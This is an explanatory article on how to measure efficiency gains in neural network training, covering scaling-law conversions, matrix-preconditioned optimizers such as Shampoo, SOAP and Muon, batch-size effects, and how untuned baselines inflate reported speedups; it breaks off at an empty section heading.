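# Measuring algorithmic efficiency gains in neural network training

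## What it means to train a network more efficiently

An algorithmic efficiency gain in neural network training is a reduction in the resources needed to train a network to a given level of performance. The reduction comes from a better method rather than faster or cheaper hardware. The method may be a new rule for updating the network, a new architecture, or a better choice of training data. Training large models is expensive, and most of the expense can be in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text. Pretraining made up over 95% of the training cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, according to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025). The paper also lists ten new training methods whose inventors claimed speedups of 1.4 to 3 times over the usual method, though hardly any had come into use for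 large models by then. To judge such a claim, a reader has to know what the speedup measures and what is being compared.

### A training run

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Language models range from about a hundred million parameters to hundreds of billions. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the right token.

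Training proceeds in steps, also called iterations. In each step, the computer draws a batch of training text, runs the network on it, and computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, then moves all the weights slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. The learning rate sets how far they move. In most runs it rises from near zero to a peak over the first steps (the warmup), then decays to near zero by the end. A high learning rate makes fast progress, but noise from each batch keeps the weights fluctuating. The decay reduces these fluctuations, which is why much of the visible drop in loss comes late.

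Most recipes also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step. Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, explain that in many modern networks only the direction of a weight matrix affects the output. Ordinary updates make the matrix grow, and as it grows, its direction changes less with each step. Weight decay limits this growth, so in practice it helps determine how fast the network learns.

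Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate and weight decay. For a model with 130 million parameters, Wen and colleagues settled on a peak learning rate of 0.008 and a weight decay of 0.1, which together shrink every weight by 0.08% per step at the peak. They used batches of about half a million tokens and trained for about 5,000 steps, the first 2,000 of which were warmup.

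The loss that matters is the final validation loss, measured on text the model was not trained on. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023) stresses this because a method can lower the training loss quickly and still do poorly on new data. The gap between training and validation loss is small for language models that see each piece of text only once.

The baseline, the established method that a new one has to beat, is usually AdamW, a modified version of Adam. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, noticed that the common way of adding weight decay, which shrinks weights toward zero, to Adam was not true weight decay, because Adam rescaled the shrinkage along with the gradient.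 As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, weights with large gradients therefore shrank less. AdamW applies the shrinkage separately. It was long the standard for language models, though *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that Muon, an optimizer that transforms each weight matrix as a whole, has begun to replace it.

### Four units of cost

Researchers measure a training run in steps, tokens, FLOP or wall-clock time. The number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by the tokens in each batch. Hägele and colleagues' basic run takes 50,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or roughly 25 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, which *Dion* (2025) puts at about a million steps.

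FLOP are floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that the hardware performs. A standard approximation is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

with two operations per weight and token for running the network and four for computing the gradient. For Llama 3 405B that gives about 3.8 × 10^25. The formula leaves out the optimizer's own arithmetic, which Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, describe as typically a small fraction of the total. On this formula, then, a saving in tokens on a fixed model is the same saving in FLOP.

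Wall-clock time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, and a new method may change both. Suppose the baseline reaches a certain loss in 10,000 steps of 1.00 second each. A new optimizer reaches the same loss in 7,000 steps, but each step takes 1.15 seconds because it requires more computation.

| | Baseline | New method | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needed | 10,000 | 7,000 | 1.43 |
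| Time per step | 1.00 s | 1.15 s | 0.87 |
| Total time | 10,000 s | 8,050 s | 1.24 |

The speedup is the number of steps or the amount of time the baseline needs, divided by what the new method needs. Here it is 1.43 in steps and 1.24 in time, so slower steps cancel nearly half of the apparent gain. If each step took 1.43 times as long as the baseline's, the new method would save no time.

A 15% overhead is realistic for some of these methods. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) finds that Muon takes 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as Adam when fine-tuning an image model on a single processor. On the language model Llama 2-7B, Muon appeared to take 2.3 to 2.9 times as long, but the two optimizers used different schemes for dividing the work among processors, so the difference mostly reflects the schemes. Overhead in large runs also depends on how the work is divided. *Dion* cites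 an estimate that Muon would add only 0.5% overhead to a run of Llama 405B's size, but objects that the estimate assumes no duplicated work, which the existing distributed version could not avoid.

No unit of measurement is reliable in all settings. Wen and colleagues count tokens, arguing that good implementations keep the overhead of such optimizers under 10%. Dahl and colleagues measure wall-clock time because, they argue, entrants in an open competition can redefine what a step is, which makes step counts meaningless. Step counts also mislead whenever the batch size changes, since a run with larger batches can take fewer steps while using just as many tokens. Wall-clock comparisons, however, require everyone to use the same hardware and software.

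Percentages cause a more trivial confusion. "30% fewer steps" and "1.43 times faster" are the same claim, since 1 / 0.70 = 1.43. A "30% speedup" is a smaller gain, because it means 1.3 times faster, or 23% fewer steps. When Ferbach and colleagues report "40% savings in compute", they mean that the baseline needs 1.4 times as much compute, which is a saving of 29% in the usual sense.

### When a run counts as finished

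The worked example assumed the same target loss for both methods. Without a shared target, it is often impossible to say which run is faster. Dahl and colleagues plotted two runs of the same image classifier, which ended with validation errors of 24.0% and 24.4%. The two curves crossed repeatedly, even when the plot showed only the best error so far, so which run was ahead depended on when they were compared. They propose fixing a target in advance and measuring the steps or time each run needs to reach it (steps-to-target or time-to-target), though they concede that any target is somewhat arbitrary.

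Learning-rate decay makes comparisons partway through training misleading as well as noisy. Halfway through a 100,000-step run, the learning rate is still high, and the loss is higher than at the end of a run planned for 50,000 steps. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the final loss is best when the length of the schedule roughly matches the length of the run. They argue that neglecting this contributed to an earlier, mistaken conclusion about how large models should be. They also found that AdamW overtook Adam only about 80% of the way through training, so a comparison at 70% would have favored Adam. Wen and colleagues likewise saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times during the decay.

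For language models, many researchers therefore let both runs finish, compare the final losses, and convert the difference into a saving.

### Turning a gap in loss into a saving in compute

The conversion relies on a scaling law, an empirical formula for how the loss falls as training grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the basic form as

L(C) = L_inf + A · C^(−α).

Here C is the training computation, L_inf is the loss that no amount of computation can get below, and A and α are positive constants fitted to data. On logarithmic axes, the excess loss, L − L_inf, falls along a nearly straight line with slope −α, at least over the range that the experiments cover.

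The exponent is small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which fitted a law without a floor, put it at about 0.054. With α = 0.05, halving the excess loss takes 2^20 times the computation, or about a million times. By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in loss is worth a lot. Suppose that at equal computation C a new method ends with an excess loss 1% below the baseline's. The baseline would match it with a larger amount C′, where

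A · C′^(−α) = 0.99 · A · C^(−α), so C′ / C = 0.99^(−1/α) = 0.99^(−20) ≈ 1.22.

The 1% reduction in loss is equivalent to using 1.22 times the compute, and this ratio is the compute-efficiency gain. Because small changes in loss correspond to much larger changes in compute, an error of half a percent in one of the losses shifts the estimated gain by about 10%.

Hägele and colleagues fitted such curves to AdamW, Muon and their own variant of Muon, with the floor set to zero, and got exponents near 0.05 for all three. To reach a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon (uncertainty range 1.49 to 1.63). By the formula, this gain corresponds to a loss only about 2% lower at equal compute.

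### Tokens per parameter

More computation can go into a larger model or into more text, and a fair comparison has to hold this choice in view. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models and fitted a law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concludes that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as the compute budget increases. Its estimates come to about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.2 billion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and 205 billion for one with ten billion. The paper tests this rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and the same compute budget, on nearly every task.

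The Chinchilla ratio expresses the length of a training run as a multiple of 20 tokens per parameter, which is a rule of thumb. A model with 1.2 billion parameters gets about 24 billion tokens at a ratio of 1 and 192 billion at a ratio of 8. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups have confirmed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, though one found a lower ratio to be best for higher-quality data. Developers often deliberately train far past 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterwards. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, a Chinchilla ratio of about 95.

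The two-term law also explains a discrepancy between published exponents that can badly distort a conversion from loss to compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares an exponent of about 0.05 from the 2020 work with values of about 0.3 from Hoffmann and colleagues. The larger value applies to parameters and tokens separately, in a law with a floor. If both grow as the square root of compute, an exponent of 0.35 for each becomes about 0.175 for compute. Suppose the loss is 2.6, the improvement is 0.026, and the floor is 1.7, a value chosen for illustration. The improvement is then equivalent to 1.22 times the compute under the floorless law with α = 0.05, and a similar 1.18 times under the law with the floor and α = 0.175. The exponent and floor must come from the same fit, because combining the floor from the second law with the exponent from the first would give 1.80.

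When the model's size is fixed, tokens are the natural unit for measuring efficiency. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) compute the token-equivalent speedup by dividing the number of tokens AdamW would need to match the new method's final loss by the number the new method used. They train AdamW at Chinchilla ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8, fit a curve through the final losses, and find where it meets the new method's loss. If a new optimizer uses 24 billion tokens to reach a loss that the AdamW curve reaches at 28.8 billion, the speedup is 1.2. This avoids having to run AdamW for exactly 28.8 billion tokens, but the accuracy of the result depends on the fitted curve.

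### Why the answer depends on the target

A single speedup figure fully describes a method only if the two loss curves are parallel on logarithmic axes. In that case, the new method shifts the whole curve left by a constant factor, so the speedup is the same at every target loss. Hägele and colleagues' three curves are nearly parallel within the range they tested.

Wen and colleagues observed that a number of optimizers reduce loss quickly at first and then level off, so an easy target overstates their efficiency gains. The measured gain also depends on the length of the run. In the two-term law with β = 0.35, the token term at a Chinchilla ratio of 8 is about half of what it is at 1. Extra tokens then lower the baseline's loss by less, so the same gap in loss equals roughly twice the percentage of extra tokens.

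The slopes can also differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's compute-efficiency gain was 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Such a gain is scale-dependent, meaning that its size changes with the amount of training computation, so it can be quoted only for a given scale.

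## How second-order optimizers reduce the number of steps

A second-order optimizer uses the curvature of the loss, or an estimate of it, to shape each step. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. A loss with only two weights is enough to show why it matters:

L(x, y) = ½ (100x² + y²).

The curvature is 100 along x and 1 along y, so the surface is a valley with steep sides and an almost level floor. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient, (100x, y), times the step size η, which multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. With η = 1/100, x reaches zero in one step, but y keeps 99% of its value at every step and takes 459 steps to shrink a hundredfold. A larger η does not help much. The best choice, 2/101, still takes 231 steps, and above 2/100 each step leaves x farther from zero than before, so the run diverges.

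Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction. The step becomes (x, y), which leads straight to the minimum, so one step is enough. For any number of weights, the update is

θ ← θ − H⁻¹g,

where θ is the list of all weights, g is the gradient, and H is the Hessian, the matrix that holds the curvature for every pair of weights. A network's loss is only roughly quadratic, and only near the current weights, so Newton's method would need many steps there too. But the steep directions would no longer limit progress along the flat ones.

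### Why the full matrix is out of reach

A small language model with 150 million weights has a Hessian with 2.25 × 10^16 entries, or about 90,000 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting a matrix with N rows takes on the order of N³ operations, here about 3 × 10^24. Training the same model on 3 billion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP, so a single Newton step would take about as much compute as a million training runs.

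Newton's method also has a mathematical problem. In some directions a network's loss curves downward, and dividing by a negative curvature turns the step uphill. The usual remedy is to keep only one of the two terms that make up the Hessian:

H = JᵀSJ + (a term from the curvature of the network's own outputs).

J gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight, and S is the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. The first term, JᵀSJ, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. For the standard language-modelling loss it has no negative curvature, so the Gauss-Newton update,

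θ ← θ − (JᵀSJ)⁻¹g,

points downhill. The matrix is as large as the Hessian, however, so practical optimizers put something much smaller in its place. The matrix by which an optimizer multiplies the gradient is its preconditioner.

### From Adam to SOAP

Adam's preconditioner has one number per weight. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
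w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε),

with every operation applied to each weight separately. Here β₁ and β₂ set how long the two averages last, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam does not measure curvature, but gradients tend to be large in steep directions, so dividing by their typical size has a similar effect.

This works only if the steep directions line up with individual weights. Rotate the valley by 45 degrees, so that it runs diagonally between x and y. Its Hessian is now

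| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| y | 49.5 | 50.5 |

The curvature along each weight's axis is 50.5. The steep and flat directions still exist, but they are combinations of x and y, so rescaling x and y separately can't even them out.

K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, takes such combinations into account within each layer. Suppose a layer's weights form a matrix W with m rows and n columns. Let a be the layer's input for one example, and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. That example contributes δaᵀ to the layer's gradient matrix G. The layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix is the average, over examples, of the Kronecker product of aaᵀ and δδᵀ, a large matrix that contains every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. K-FAC averages the two factors separately:

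A = average of aaᵀ, D = average of δδᵀ
W ← W − η · D⁻¹GA⁻¹.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has 2.8 × 10^14 entries, while A and D together have 34 million. The approximation would be exact if a and δ were statistically independent, which they are not.

Shampoo also uses one matrix for the rows and one for the columns, but builds both from the gradient matrix alone. In the form that Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying Shampoo*, give, without momentum, the update is

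L ← β₂L + (1 − β₂)GGᵀ
R ← β₂R + (1 − β₂)GᵀG
W ← W − η · L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

L records how the rows of the gradient vary together, and R does the same for the columns. Both contain squared gradients, so the fourth root of each is proportional to the square root of the gradient's scale. Dividing by both roots therefore divides by the full scale, as dividing by √v does in Adam. Many later versions use an exponent of −1/2 on each side instead of −1/4, which did better in every setting Eschenhagen and colleagues tested.

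SOAP runs Adam in the coordinates that Shampoo finds. Let Q_L and Q_R hold the eigenvectors of L and R, the perpendicular directions along which the rows and columns of the gradient vary independently. Each step has three parts:

1. Rotate the gradient into these coordinates: G′ = Q_LᵀGQ_R.
2. Apply Adam to G′, entry by entry, to get an update N.
3. Rotate back: W ← W − η · Q_L N Q_Rᵀ.

In the diagonal valley, the new axes would run along the steep and flat directions, so rescaling each axis separately would work again. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that SOAP is exactly Adam if Q_L and Q_R are identity matrices.

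### Muon

Muon, with which developers trained the open models Kimi K2 and GLM-5 according to NVIDIA, stores no curvature estimate. It keeps a running sum of gradients, M, and orthogonalises it. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular directions, and another rotation. The sizes of the stretches, which lie on the diagonal of Σ, are the singular values. Muon sets them all to 1:

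M ← βM + G
W ← W − η · UVᵀ.

Directions that are faint in the averaged gradient then move the weights as far as the dominant ones.

Computing U and V exactly is slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with the Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix products. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. Then it repeats

X ← 3.4445X − 4.775(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X,

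usually five times. Each pass leaves U and V alone and changes every singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵. A singular value of 0.01 goes to 0.034, 0.118, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. One that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.77. A fifty-fold difference has shrunk to about 10%, and in practice this rough result is good enough. Muon applies only to the weight matrices inside the network. AdamW usually handles the rest, such as the input and output layers.

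The case for calling Muon second-order rests on its kinship with Shampoo. Suppose Shampoo forgot all earlier gradients, so that L = GGᵀ and R = GᵀG. With G = UΣVᵀ, L^(−1/4) is UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and R^(−1/4) is VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ, and

L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4) = UΣ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ.

This is Muon's update without momentum. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) derives the same result for SOAP and calls Muon "the simplest instantiation of a second-order optimizer". *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) defines a method as second-order if its preconditioner mixes weights and first-order if it rescales each weight separately.

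These are loose uses of "second-order". UVᵀ can also be derived without curvature, as the direction of steepest descent when the step's largest singular value has a fixed limit. "Matrix-preconditioned" is a safer description of the whole family. The averages that Muon leaves out do seem to help somewhat. Eschenhagen and colleagues compared the optimizers on a 320-million-parameter model, using exact matrix computations at every step. On the same number of tokens, Shampoo reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 25.26 and Muon 25.68, a difference of about 0.016 in loss.

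### What each step costs

The table gives the requirements for a square n × n weight matrix, with momentum included throughout.

| Optimizer | Numbers stored per weight | Main extra work per step |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2 | a few operations per weight |
| K-FAC | 3 | averaging and inverting two n × n matrices |
| Shampoo | 3 | two matrix products and two inverse roots |
| SOAP | 6 | two sets of eigenvectors, plus rotations in and out |
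| Muon | 1 | about 15 matrix products |

K-FAC and Shampoo store two more numbers per weight if they keep the inverses for reuse. For non-square matrices, the larger factor takes up most of the memory. One model used by Khona and colleagues has layers of 4,096 by 21,504, and SOAP would store about 13 numbers per weight if it were applied to the whole matrix at once.

Muon adds little computation when batches are large. One Newton-Schulz iteration on an n × n matrix takes three matrix products, or 6n³ FLOP, while ordinary training of that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6n²B FLOP. Five iterations therefore increase computation by a fraction 5n/B. For Llama 3 405B, n is 16,384 and B is 16 million, which gives 0.5%, the estimate that *Dion* cites. With n = 4,096 and a batch of only 32,000 tokens, the fraction would be 64%. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts the overhead in wall-clock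 time below 3%, though splitting the matrices across many processors can add to it.

The computation for Shampoo and SOAP also grows as n³, but graphics processors compute inverse roots and eigenvectors much less efficiently than plain products. Implementations therefore tend to recompute them only occasionally, for example every ten steps. Khona and colleagues found that the standard SOAP code, which recomputes the eigenvectors infrequently and leaves out the current gradient when it does, became unstable with large batches. A 621-million-parameter model recovered from repeated loss spikes, but training of an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Recomputing at every step, with the current gradient included, removed the spikes but required more computation.

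### Why the saving depends on batch size

The one-step solution of the valley assumed an exact gradient. In training, the gradient comes from a batch and contains noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, analyse a noisy quadratic model, which is a valley like the one above, usually with many more directions, and with random error in every gradient. In a direction with curvature h, the expected loss after t steps of gradient descent is

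(1 − ηh)^(2t) · L₀ + [1 − (1 − ηh)^(2t)] · ηc / (2B(2 − ηh)).

L₀ is the starting loss, c is the variance of the noise for one example, and B is the batch size. The first term is what remains of the starting error, and it shrinks faster with larger steps. The second term comes from the noise and rises until it levels off, at a value that is higher for larger steps and lower for larger batches.

In the flat direction of the valley, h is 1. Gradient descent with η = 1/100 has a noise floor of 0.0025c/B. A full Newton step has a floor of 0.5c/B, which is 199 times higher. Suppose the target lies near the lower floor. Newton's method can reach it with steps 1/100 as long, but the flat direction then takes 459 steps again. It can also keep the full step and use a batch 199 times larger. It then needs one step and 199B examples, while gradient descent needs 459 steps and 459B examples. Newton's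 method therefore takes 459 times fewer steps but uses only 2.3 times less data.

When batches are small, gradient noise limits the step size, so knowing the curvature helps little. Larger batches average out the noise until curvature becomes the limit, and a better preconditioner then saves many steps. Learning-rate decay weakens this dependence on batch size because it lowers the noise floor late in the run.

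In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) used optimizers simpler than second-order methods and measured the steps needed to reach a goal error at different batch sizes. Doubling the batch size almost exactly halved the number of steps up to a point called the critical batch size. Beyond it, each doubling saved fewer steps, and eventually none. A batch larger than the critical size can still save time if enough processors are available, but it uses more data and computation to reach the same error.

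McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found a way to predict it from the gradient noise scale, the variance of single-example gradients relative to the squared length of the true gradient. The prediction was right to within an order of magnitude across tasks whose critical batch sizes ran from 20 to over 10 million. In their model,

steps = S_min · (1 + B_crit / B),

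where S_min is the number of steps with an unlimited batch. At a tenth of the critical batch size, a run takes 11 times S_min. At ten times the critical size it takes only 1.1 times S_min, but ten times as much data. The noise scale also changes during training, so the critical batch size depends on the target.

Shallue and colleagues tested only plain gradient descent and versions with momentum. Zhang and colleagues added Adam and K-FAC, and both had much larger critical batch sizes than gradient descent with momentum, as the noisy quadratic model predicted. Preconditioning also helped somewhat at small batch sizes, where momentum made no difference.

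### Muon at large batch sizes

By the same reasoning, Muon's advantage over AdamW should grow with batch size, and most of the evidence supports this. In experiments by Eschenhagen and colleagues, increasing the batch from 64 to 256 sequences raised AdamW's perplexity from 27.09 to 27.74 and lowered Muon's from 25.89 to 25.68. They tested only these two sizes and caution against firm conclusions.

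Essential AI tested a wider range of batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens. It divided the number of tokens AdamW needed to reach a target loss by the number Muon needed. For a one-billion-parameter model, this ratio stayed above 1 and held steady or rose as the batch grew. Comparing only critical batch sizes, the largest that waste no tokens, would not have shown Muon's full advantage. At one target loss, the critical batch size was 3.5 million tokens for both optimizers, but AdamW's token use rose faster beyond that point.

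By contrast, *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports that Muon generally needed fewer steps and less data than AdamW on a 320-million-parameter model, but that its lead narrowed at the largest batches. Lower momentum raised Muon's critical batch size, so the momentum setting may explain some of the disagreement.

Khona and colleagues tested batches of up to 100 million tokens, well beyond Essential AI's range, and found that AdamW degraded while Muon and SOAP held up. However, many of their models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. If 8 of 128 are active, each sub-network receives about 6 million of the 100 million tokens, so only the shared parts of the model process the full batch. The learning rates are a larger concern, because Khona and colleagues did not search for the best one for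 each optimizer at each batch size. Instead, they matched the typical update size across optimizers and scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size.

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) give reason to doubt such rules in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*. They tested 216 rules in language modelling and 648 on images for adjusting the settings of Muon and its accompanying AdamW as the batch grows. No rule was best in both. In language modelling, a square-root rule did worse than leaving the settings unchanged once batches reached a million tokens. Some of AdamW's decline in the NVIDIA experiments may therefore come from poorly chosen learning rates.

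Dang and colleagues then tuned five optimizers separately at every batch size, always training on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP had the lowest loss from 128,000 to a million tokens per batch, by up to 0.012. At 2 million it fell to third place, 0.021 behind Shampoo. Muon's loss was 0.0035 lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens and 0.0037 higher at 2 million. Gaps this small could reverse with a slightly different hyperparameter search. SOAP's change in position is harder to explain that way, so a ranking of matrix-preconditioned optimizers at one batch size may not hold at another.

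They also investigated why larger batches hurt training. Partway through a Muon run, they increased the batch size sixteen-fold but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 directions of sharpest curvature, out of about 85 million. Shortly after the switch, this closed 35% to 59.5% of the gap to a run that used small batches throughout. Doing the same for 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. A small fraction of directions, the steepest ones, therefore causes much of the gap, as in the two-weight valley.

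### How many steps full curvature could save

Shampoo, SOAP and Muon all discard most of the curvature information. Abreu and colleagues trained language models with 45 and 150 million parameters using the full Gauss-Newton matrix to measure how many steps the discarded information could save.

One implementation of the Gauss-Newton method avoids storing the Gauss-Newton matrix by solving an equivalent problem. At each step, it replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current weights, and the loss with a quadratic one. The lowest point of the resulting surface is exactly the point that the Gauss-Newton update would reach. The implementation searches for this point with Muon, which takes many small inner steps on successive pieces of the batch. It then tries several step lengths towards the point it found and keeps the one with the lowest true loss, and this whole procedure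 counts as one step.

The main experiment measures how many steps the larger model takes to reach a validation loss of 3.25. Each method used a batch size well above its critical batch size, so even larger batches would barely reduce the number of steps. All runs started from a model that had already been trained briefly with AdamW.

| Method | Batch (tokens) | Steps to loss 3.25 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
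| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | about 35 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |

Abreu and colleagues found that full Gauss-Newton needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP and 16 times fewer than Muon. Their abstract gives the 5.4 figure for "strong baselines like SOAP and Muon", but it applies only to SOAP. Muon also used a batch six times smaller than Gauss-Newton's, which the researchers justify by noting that Muon gained almost nothing from batches above 40 million tokens.

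The tuning was reasonable but coarse. At 150 million parameters, Abreu and colleagues tried three learning rates, roughly threefold apart, and a few values of the averaging settings for each baseline. They adjusted Gauss-Newton by hand because a full search would have taken too much compute. For the comparison of how quickly each optimizer reached a loss of 3.25, they ran another small search over learning rates for SOAP and Gauss-Newton, but kept the best AdamW and Muon settings from earlier runs at 40 million tokens. A finer search might narrow the gaps, though it seems unlikely to close a fivefold one.

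A second experiment fixed the data at 3 billion tokens and varied the batch size. Up to 4 million tokens per batch, SOAP and Gauss-Newton ended with similar losses, so the full matrix gave almost no benefit. At 120 million tokens per batch, which allowed only 20 steps, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 and AdamW stayed above 4.4. To reach 3.4, AdamW needed batches of 1.2 million tokens, or about 2,500 steps. Gauss-Newton also had the largest critical batch size. For a target loss of 3.4, AdamW's step count levelled off near 4 million tokens per batch and SOAP's and Muon's fell little beyond 12 million, while Gauss-Newton's was still falling at 40 million.

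The layerwise version solves a separate problem for each layer, ignoring interactions between layers. It took 78 steps, 1.4 times as many as the full method, while SOAP took 3.7 times as many as the layerwise version. Shampoo and SOAP also treat layers separately, so most of their shortfall must come from their rough approximations of the curvature within each layer. This is encouraging for designing practical optimizers, because curvature across layers would be much harder to store. Another variant used the exact loss instead of its quadratic approximation and did no better, which suggests that curvature beyond second order adds little.

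The experiment measures how many steps better curvature information could save, but these savings do not shorten training because each step is very large. The inner batches for the larger model held about 131,000 tokens, so one step on 240 million tokens contains about 1,800 inner steps of Muon, and the 54 steps contain nearly 100,000. The inner steps have to run one after another, so adding processors would not reduce their number. Abreu and colleagues report that their implementation is about 1.5 times slower than standard training, apparently when processing the same amount of data. The runs to 3.25 took 2 to 3 days for AdamW and Muon, and 15 to 30 days for SOAP and both forms of Gauss-Newton.

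Abreu and colleagues expect that a better inner search could reduce the count below 54 steps, since theirs only approximates the Gauss-Newton update. The largest model they trained had 150 million parameters, so it is unknown whether savings of this size would persist in models a thousand times larger.

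## How an untuned baseline creates a false speedup

A poorly tuned baseline raises the measured speedup just as improving the new method does. A 1% difference in excess loss can correspond to a difference of more than 20% in compute, so even a small tuning error can matter. Researchers can introduce an error this large without noticing if their hyperparameters happen to suit the new method better than the baseline.

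### A weight-decay schedule for Muon

Apte proposed a version of Muon called Muon-SW in 2026. It changes how strongly weight decay acts during a run. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every weight at step t by the fraction η_t · λ, where η_t is the current learning rate and λ is a constant. Muon-SW multiplies this fraction by the current learning rate as a share of its peak, η_max:

constant decay: w ← w · (1 − η_t λ)
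Muon-SW: w ← w · (1 − η_t λ · η_t / η_max).

Both rules apply the same weight decay at the peak learning rate, but Muon-SW applies less than the other rule as the learning rate falls. With the same λ and a cosine-shaped schedule, Muon-SW applies 73% as much decay as the other rule over the whole run.

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured how much of Muon-SW's advantage remains when both methods get equal tuning. The experiment took 81 runs on a single graphics processor. It trained mixture-of-experts models of three sizes, with 1.9, 3.9 and 15 million active parameters (those that process any one token), on 120 tokens per active parameter. Xin first gave both methods the same learning rate and weight decay, using a formula from Microsoft's report on its MAI-Base-2 model. At the smallest size, Muon-SW's final loss, measured per byte of text instead of per token, was 0.035 bits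 lower, a gap equivalent to 1.52 times the compute.

Xin then searched for the best settings of each method separately, varying the learning rate and its product with the weight decay. Xin fitted a quadratic surface to the results to estimate each method's optimum, then retrained both there with four random seeds. The gap shrank to 0.0026 bits per byte (95% confidence interval 0.0018 to 0.0034), equivalent to using 1.03 times the compute. Muon-SW did better with all four seeds, so a small advantage is probably real.

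The shared weight decay was too strong for both methods, especially the baseline. At the shared learning rate, the best weight decay was 0.19 times the shared value for the baseline, which uses constant decay, and 0.27 times for Muon-SW. Most of the apparent gain came from weakening an excessive weight decay, which lowering λ also does.

At the two larger sizes, Xin varied only the weight decay and kept the learning rate from the formula. The table uses this simpler search for all three sizes, so the smallest model's remaining gap is somewhat larger than it was with the full search.

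| Active parameters | Gap at shared setting (bits per byte) | Gap after tuning | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The surviving share doubles partly because the gap at the shared setting shrinks. If that gap had stayed at 0.0350, the share at the largest size would be 15%. The gap at the shared setting mostly reflects how far the formula's value is from the baseline's optimum, which has little to do with the merits of Muon-SW. The gap after tuning is the better guide to those merits, and it grows by 43%.

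The evidence for this growth is thin. Xin used one seed per setting at the two larger sizes, and the increase of 0.0015 is only about twice the variation in the gap between seeds at the smallest size. The fitted optimum also lay outside the tested range for Muon-SW at the middle size and for both methods at the largest, so a finer search could change these gaps. Xin planned a fourth size, with 51 million active parameters, but did not train it.

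### Search ranges, trials, seeds and targets

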